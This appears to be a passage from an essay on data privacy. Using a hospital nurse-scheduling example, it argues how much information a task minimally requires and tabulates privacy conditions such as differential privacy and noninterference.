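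The minimum information a task needs depends on how good the result has to be. Someone who wants the exact total of 20 expenses has to provide 20 exact amounts. If an error of up to $1,000 is acceptable, amounts rounded to the nearest hundred dollars are enough, since each is off by at most $50. Some tasks, such as recommending a holiday, can be done well with details missing, while others, such as filing a tax return, may go wrong if a single number is missing.

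The essay presents this as an informal conjecture, but simple cases follow from information theory. Suppose the hospital asks an outside planner to schedule its nurses, and each of 16 equally likely levels of demand requires a different schedule. A planner who always sends back the right schedule must receive at least 4 bits about the level of demand, by the data processing inequality.

The hospital could avoid even this by asking for all 16 schedules and choosing the right one itself. *Entanglement* treats such a request as cheating because it replaces one task with a much harder one. That objection holds for chess, where nobody could write down a move for every position, but 16 schedules are manageable. The hospital could also ask the planner for a scheduling program and run it on its own computers. The planner would then learn nothing about demand, but the program would receive that information,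 which doesn't help if the hospital is worried about what the program might do.

The conjecture is therefore plausible for tasks with too many possible situations to prepare for separately. However, the minimum a planner must know about the setting doesn't necessarily include information about the secret. The planner needs to know roughly how many patients there are, and this may reveal almost nothing about Ana's illness. If the number of patients is itself the secret, the planner can't be well informed without learning it. Dwork and Naor's proof implies that somebody who knows Ana's diagnosis could always use the number of patients to pass it on. Without such a person, the hospital may be able to give the planner what the job requires at very little risk to Ana.

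The following table applies each condition to the hospital's weekly admission counts:

| Condition | What it restricts | What it assumes about readers' background | How it fails | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalenius's goal | Anything new that readers could learn about Ana from the counts | Nothing | A neighbour who saw the ambulance learns from the flu count that Ana probably has flu | All useful counts |
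| Differential privacy | The effect of Ana's record on the counts | Nothing | Readers infer Ana's infection from her family's records, and the risk grows with every table she appears in | Accuracy, especially for rare illnesses |
| Noninterference | Any effect of any patient's record | Nothing | No real count satisfies it, and readers can still infer Ana's illness from other sources | Every count based on patients' records |
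| Limit on leakage | The average number of bits about Ana's illness, or the chance of guessing it | How probable readers think each illness is | A low average hides a small chance of revealing her illness completely, and repeated tables add to the leak | Detail in the tables, and the work of estimating probabilities |
| Named background | What readers with the listed knowledge can conclude about Ana | Readers have no relevant facts or methods beyond the list | Another hospital's table supplies the missing fact | Research into what readers know, and regular reviews |
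| Ability test | What the hired testers can discover about Ana | Readers know no more than the testers and are no more skilled | A reader with better software or an extra document succeeds where the testers failed | The testers' time, for each new table and whenever readers' tools improve |
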